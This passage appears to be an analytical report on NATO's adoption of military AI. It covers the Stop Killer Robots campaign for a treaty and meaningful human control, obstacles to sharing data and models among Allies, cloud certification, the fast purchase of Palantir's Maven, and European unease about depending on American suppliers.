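Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, wants states to agree instead on a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons and ensures "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It also wants states to outlaw machines that make life-or-death decisions.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued for "laws – not guidelines" at the February summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain. Two earlier summits, in The Hague and Seoul, had produced a call to action and a blueprint, neither legally binding. Before the Spanish summit, Elizabeth Minor, the campaign's head of policy, said the "unenforceable guidelines" expected from it were not enough. Minor pointed to the use of military AI in Gaza and Ukraine, and warned that battlefield technology often passes to police and border forces.

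In its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the Stop Killer Robots campaign argues that the principles states have adopted so far are "too weak and vague to prevent civilian harm". Neither document names NATO or ACT, but their criticism applies to NATO because its six principles are voluntary rules of the kind the campaign considers inadequate, and because some Allies, above all the United States, have resisted a binding treaty.

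The submission is more relevant to NATO's own software where it discusses decision support systems, which suggest targets for people to approve. It cites reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza approved large numbers of these suggestions rapidly and with minimal checks. Stop Killer Robots argues that a strike with only nominal human approval is close to one by an autonomous weapon, partly because people tend to trust a computer's suggestions (automation bias).

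An analyst who spent ten seconds on each of the 288 alerts from the hypothetical image-search tool would finish in 48 minutes. A person would have approved every target that went forward, but ten seconds may be too short to recognise a farm truck. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not cover the tool. The campaign recognises this problem and asks for further rules on such systems, which could affect ACT's work on object recognition more directly than a weapons treaty would.

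Neither document defines meaningful human control, the standard the campaign prefers, so the phrase is open to the same charge of vagueness as NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A treaty could define it, but would bind only the states that joined. If other Allies joined and the United States did not, NATO members would have different legal duties as well as different policies.

### What NATO's defenders can answer

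NATO cannot legislate for its members, so the absence of a NATO rule on autonomous weapons mainly reflects disagreement among governments. This explanation is convincing for national arsenals but less so for shared systems, because NATO's digital strategy already makes some technical requirements mandatory for Allies that join certain common networks. The Allies could set a rule on human approval for a shared targeting network in the same way. They would need consensus to adopt it, but it would bind only the countries that chose to connect.

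Some governments also doubt that new law is necessary. The United States and the United Kingdom have argued in past CCW sessions that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, since it forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks whatever the weapon. Whether this law would protect civilians depends largely on whether armies can apply it to machines that choose their own targets. But campaigners also consider it morally unacceptable for any weapon, however accurate, to reduce "a person to a data point for killing".

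Supporters of faster adoption reply that the Allies cannot safely wait. NATO warns in its autonomy plan that rivals are investing in autonomous systems to overtake the Allies. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Deen quotes, says that drones account for most of this year's casualties in Ukraine. The strongest military argument is that if an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, a rule requiring approval for each strike makes the drone useless.

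Hegseth's figure shows that drones are important, but not that autonomous ones are, because people still pilot many of them. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used. The jamming argument is a stronger case for autonomy, but only for a limited form. A drone that loses contact while flying at a target its operator has already chosen needs much less freedom than one that searches for people to attack.

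## Why adoption is slow and uneven across the alliance

National armies don't have to adopt the results of successful experiments at Allied Command Transformation (ACT). Suppose ACT had built the hypothetical image-search tool and it had done well in trials. Before a Polish or Spanish brigade could use it, the Allies would have to supply images, clear the tool to handle classified information and find computers to run it. Someone would also have to test and buy it, and each government would have to decide to field it. NATO officials and outside analysts describe delays at almost every step but rarely measure them, so most of the evidence about where delays occur is informed opinion.

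### Data and secrecy

NATO has no central intelligence agency to supply the images. Zuber and Herr (2026), in *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, describe 32 national systems for producing intelligence, with each government choosing what to share, when and with whom. NATO's Intelligence Fusion Centre pools some of this material, but national restrictions and a lack of trust have limited what it can do. NATO urges a "responsibility to share" but cannot enforce it.

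Secrecy markings determine who may see an AI tool's results. If one Ally cleared its images for only five other countries, the remaining 26 would not be allowed to see what the tool found in those images.

Buying satellite images from companies avoids part of the problem. In a project called SINBAD, NATO and the American company Planet Labs use AI to spot changes in military activity, according to Defense One's *NATO innovation chief*. But Maj. Gen. Paul Lynch, the British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, told a conference in Colorado in May 2026 that commercial data enters NATO "mostly through exceptions and workarounds, not designed pathways". He said NATO still needs new rules on data use, classification, contracts and release to other countries, according to Military Times.

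Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads ACT, apparently also blames old security policies for limiting the exchange of classified information. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) attributes these remarks to him, citing the newsletter Rapporteur. A second-hand account from a Russian state outlet is poor evidence of what Vandier said, but the obstacle itself is well attested, since Lynch and the Atlantic Council brief describe much the same thing. Only the Allies, not ACT, can change these rules.

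### Two models and one railway yard

Even when Allies do share, their AI tools may produce conflicting results. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* describes a scenario that Lynch put to the conference. Two Allies each have an image-analysis model trained on their own national images, labels and priorities, and they send contradictory reports to the same NATO commander. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, "on what basis, with what confidence".

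Results from different allies' models can be hard to compare because the allies may label their training images differently. Suppose Ally A's model detects 40 military vehicles in a railway yard with 90% confidence, and Ally B's detects 12 with 70% confidence. A commander might prefer A's result because its confidence is higher. But if A's analysts labelled every army truck as a military vehicle, while B's labelled only tanks and other armoured vehicles, the two counts could both be correct. The yard could hold 12 tanks and 28 supply trucks.

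Lynch wants agreed standards for how countries train and document their models, which in this case would reveal the different labels. He also wants standards for how much confidence is needed to act on a report in a given context. A model's confidence score may not match its success rate. A's model might be right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, perhaps because it was trained on summer images and the yard is under snow. A 60% chance could justify sending a drone for a second look but would be a very weak basis for an attack.

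The other standard on Lynch's list is attribution, a record of whose model produced a report and from what sources. This would matter even if A and B agreed, because both might have analysed the same commercial satellite picture, and the commander could easily mistake one piece of evidence for two.

Military Times reports that Lynch called for one common AI model, but Breaking Defense quotes him as wanting "common AI model documentation" and common interfaces. The direct quotation is safer to rely on, and it is a much smaller demand, because Allies could keep their own models if they described them in the same way. Some may still refuse, since describing the training images could reveal what a country's satellites can detect.

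Lynch's case was hypothetical, and he was addressing all 32 NATO governments, each of which writes its own rules on AI. He thinks the alliance can manage the task because it has had common standards for decades in areas such as air defence. He expects that the next three years will determine whether it does so before the technology advances too far.

### Incompatible clouds

According to *Testing NATO Tech* (2025), by NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT), NATO must move its networks, including the classified ones, to cloud computing before it can connect AI tools to its data. Cloud computing lets users draw on shared data centres instead of their own servers. The first site for this move is the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, which NATO runs with Ukraine in Poland. Some tools don't depend on the move, since AI FELIX, which sorts ACT's mail, runs on NATO's own premises.

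NATO's internal target for completing the move is 2030, which Zuber and Herr consider too late. They want a basic service by 2027 and the full transition by 2029. They also object to conflicting security certificates. France requires SecNumCloud, Germany applies C5 and the United States requires FedRAMP, so a supplier approved in one country may have to be certified again in the next. They argue that this harms interoperability without improving security.

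The three schemes exist, but the claim that they do harm is the judgement of two analysts, who don't estimate how many months the duplication adds. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud services to NATO, supported the brief and would benefit from simpler certification. The Atlantic Council says that donors must accept its control over content, and the problem would be real whoever paid for the research. The brief's argument against judging suppliers by location calls for more caution, because European governments and American cloud companies disagree on that point.

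The brief cites Ukraine's Delta system, which combines satellite, radar and drone data and reportedly cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from about 72 hours to two minutes. This suggests how valuable shared data can be, but it doesn't show how much time NATO is losing. Zuber and Herr warn against copying Ukraine's approach in full, because Ukraine has a single command, was fighting for survival and accepted weaker security in exchange for speed.

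### Testing, purchase and the national decision

NATO members can use the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise to check whether their systems can exchange data. Such a check would show whether a Spanish headquarters could open the image tool's reports, but not how often the reports were wrong. The overdue certification standard might have covered error rates. Without it, cautious Allies have good reason to repeat one another's tests.

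A new tool may also wait a long time for a place in a large exercise. Vandier told an audience in Washington that preparing the scenario for one takes 60 people 18 months, and that nothing new can be added in the last three. ACT aims to use AI to do this work in under two months with half the staff, according to Vandier.

Vandier also said Ukraine had exposed how cumbersome NATO's way of buying and building weapons is, when for even the best weapons "the obsolescence is nearly immediate". This complaint is mostly about national procurement offices and slow defence companies, over which ACT has no authority.

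The closest thing to a measured case is AI FELIX, a mail sorter that took about five years to go from prototype to widespread use. The dates don't show which step took longest, but five years is a long time for a tool that stayed inside NATO's own headquarters and never needed a decision by a national army.

The last step in fielding a tool meant for national forces is a separate decision by each of the 32 Allies. In an overall assessment, the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) calls adoption across European NATO countries "uneven". Lynch described a similar spread in intelligence work, where the United States and some others already process images with AI while other Allies are still considering basic questions about its use. Even if ACT delivered the same tool to every Ally on the same day, some could put it into service years after others.

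### Whether responsible-use checks are to blame

Lynch, Vandier and the Atlantic Council analysts blame slow, uneven adoption on secrecy, incompatible systems, slow procurement and national control. None of them, in these accounts, says the six principles are delaying projects. Lynch comes close to the opposite view, saying that the path to an intelligence advantage "runs primarily through governance, not necessarily through additional capability". In his scenario, the commander already has two working models but lacks the rules needed to use them together.

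The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. That claim concerns American programmes and may be right about some of them. More generally, ICDS writes that the United States increasingly puts speed first, while Europe concentrates on making AI safe, transparent and accountable. If so, some of Europe's slowness comes from deliberate caution. European Union law is a less likely cause, because the EU's AI Act, which applies in the 23 Allies that are EU members, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

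Much of the work needed to use AI responsibly is also needed to share it. A record of the training data would help with NATO's principle of traceability and would have explained the two reports on the railway yard. Tests in snow would support the principle of reliability and give the commander a useful confidence figure. An Ally that skipped both might field its model sooner, but other Allies would have less reason to trust the results. The lack of a certification process has so far been the more obvious problem for NATO, though a slow or badly designed one could add delay in future.

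### NATO's plans to go faster

NATO's main response is the 24-month target in its Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025. A product chosen on the day the Allies agreed the plan would have until June 2027, so it is too early to say whether the target works. The mandatory network rules in the January 2026 digital strategy address a different obstacle, incompatible systems. Three months later, Zuber and Herr were still calling for mandatory core standards that would cover all new cloud services by 2029. The Innovation Scale-Up Package from the 2026 Ankara summit leaves contracts to the Allies, so it does the least to address the final national decision.

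NATO's officers say the alliance has already sped up. Maj. Gen. Dominique Luzeaux, Vandier's special adviser, said it had "really changed a lot in the last three to four years", according to Defense One's *NATO has 'changed a lot' in four years, transformation leader says* (2026). Vandier says Allies operated more than 70 autonomous systems in just under three weeks at a 2024 exercise in Portugal, and that a later edition included more than 276. These figures show real growth in experimentation, which is ACT's job. NATO could provide better evidence of adoption by also publishing how many of those systems armed forces later bought.

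### Maven, the fast purchase

NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best counterexample to the charge of slowness. A representative of NATO's operational headquarters told Janes (2025) that the procurement took only six months, one of the quickest in NATO's history. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) and Palantir completed the deal on 25 March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). NATO announced it on 14 April and said that Allied Command Operations would start using the system within 30 days (Breaking Defense, *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension*, 2025).

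Rolling out Maven took longer than buying it. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises, began training selected staff on the system in August 2025. Vice Admiral James Morley told Janes (2026) that by March 2026 it was in place at the operational headquarters in Belgium and at a subordinate one in Brunssum, the Netherlands. He expected his own headquarters, Joint Force Command Norfolk, which is in the same city as ACT but belongs to NATO's operational side, to start integrating it in April or May. He said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

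Maven reached full operating capability in June 2026, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a short news digest. If that date is right, NATO took about 21 months from the start of procurement, within the 24-month limit it later set for itself.

ACT's experiments would struggle to match this. NATO bought a finished product already in use in nine member countries, and one agency bought it for one command. It also bought without competing bids, which saved time but gave rivals no chance to show they could do the job better or more cheaply. Zuber and Herr praise NATO's April 2025 adoption of an AI platform, evidently Maven, for putting required capabilities ahead of the supplier's identity. That praise is hard to reconcile with a single-source purchase.

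The brief also says that all 32 Allies can now use this common environment, whereas Fox and Lion's digest says France and Germany opted out. These statements could both be true if the brief means officers serving in NATO headquarters and the digest means national forces. In either case, NATO's rapid purchase for its own staff did not lead all 32 Allies to buy the system as quickly for their own forces.

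The speed of the deal also doesn't show how well NATO checked Maven against the principles. Maven belongs to the NATO Enterprise, so it is covered by NATO's promise of an "appropriate" risk or impact assessment before deployment. Six months could have been enough for a serious assessment, especially of software with a record of use elsewhere, or the short timeline could have led NATO to cut the assessment short. Outsiders can't judge which without seeing what NATO tested, the error rates it found and who accepted them.

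### Reliance on American suppliers

NATO chose an American company, Palantir, because that was the quickest way to get a working system, and European governments are increasingly uneasy about that choice. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reports that defence ministries want to depend less on American technology, and on Palantir in particular. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. NATO's programme director for Maven replied that a misinformation campaign had misled the public about the system.

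The worry grew in October 2026, after Ukraine accused Washington of slowing Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite service. In Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026), Palantir denied that anyone could do the same to NATO. Its executive Louis Mosley said neither Palantir nor the US government could switch off Maven, NATO's AI system.

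Even if Mosley's assurance is correct, it addresses only the part of the concern that is about access. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European Defence AI* (2026) presents a study that assesses dependence by who controls access, who can maintain and adapt the system, and whether there is a credible alternative. If nobody could switch Maven off but it stopped receiving updates, it would keep running but steadily lose its value, and quickly if Vandier is right about how fast military technology goes out of date.

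Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported in July that the US government also decides which Allies may use the AI models most capable of cyber operations, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. ICDS concludes that European Allies must be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States.

European companies are developing alternatives to Palantir's Maven. In June 2026 France took its own command system, Arcadia, which Mistral AI, Thales, Airbus and Safran helped to develop, to the interoperability exercise in Poland, according to Euronews (2026). Gen. Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French Army, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly". Ruitenberg (2026) reported that by September Thales was in "quite advanced" talks with several NATO countries about an AI command system. Yet The Jerusalem Post's *European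 defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* reports that some government and military officials say Europe still has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale, deployment and operational experience.

More suppliers would make the Allies less vulnerable to decisions in Washington, but could leave them with more systems that don't work together. If France used Arcadia, a neighbour used a Thales product and NATO's headquarters used Maven, Lynch's commander would receive reports from three systems instead of one. Common documentation and interfaces would make that manageable and make any one supplier easier to replace. The Allies would have to agree on the documentation and interfaces before each country had built its forces around a different product.
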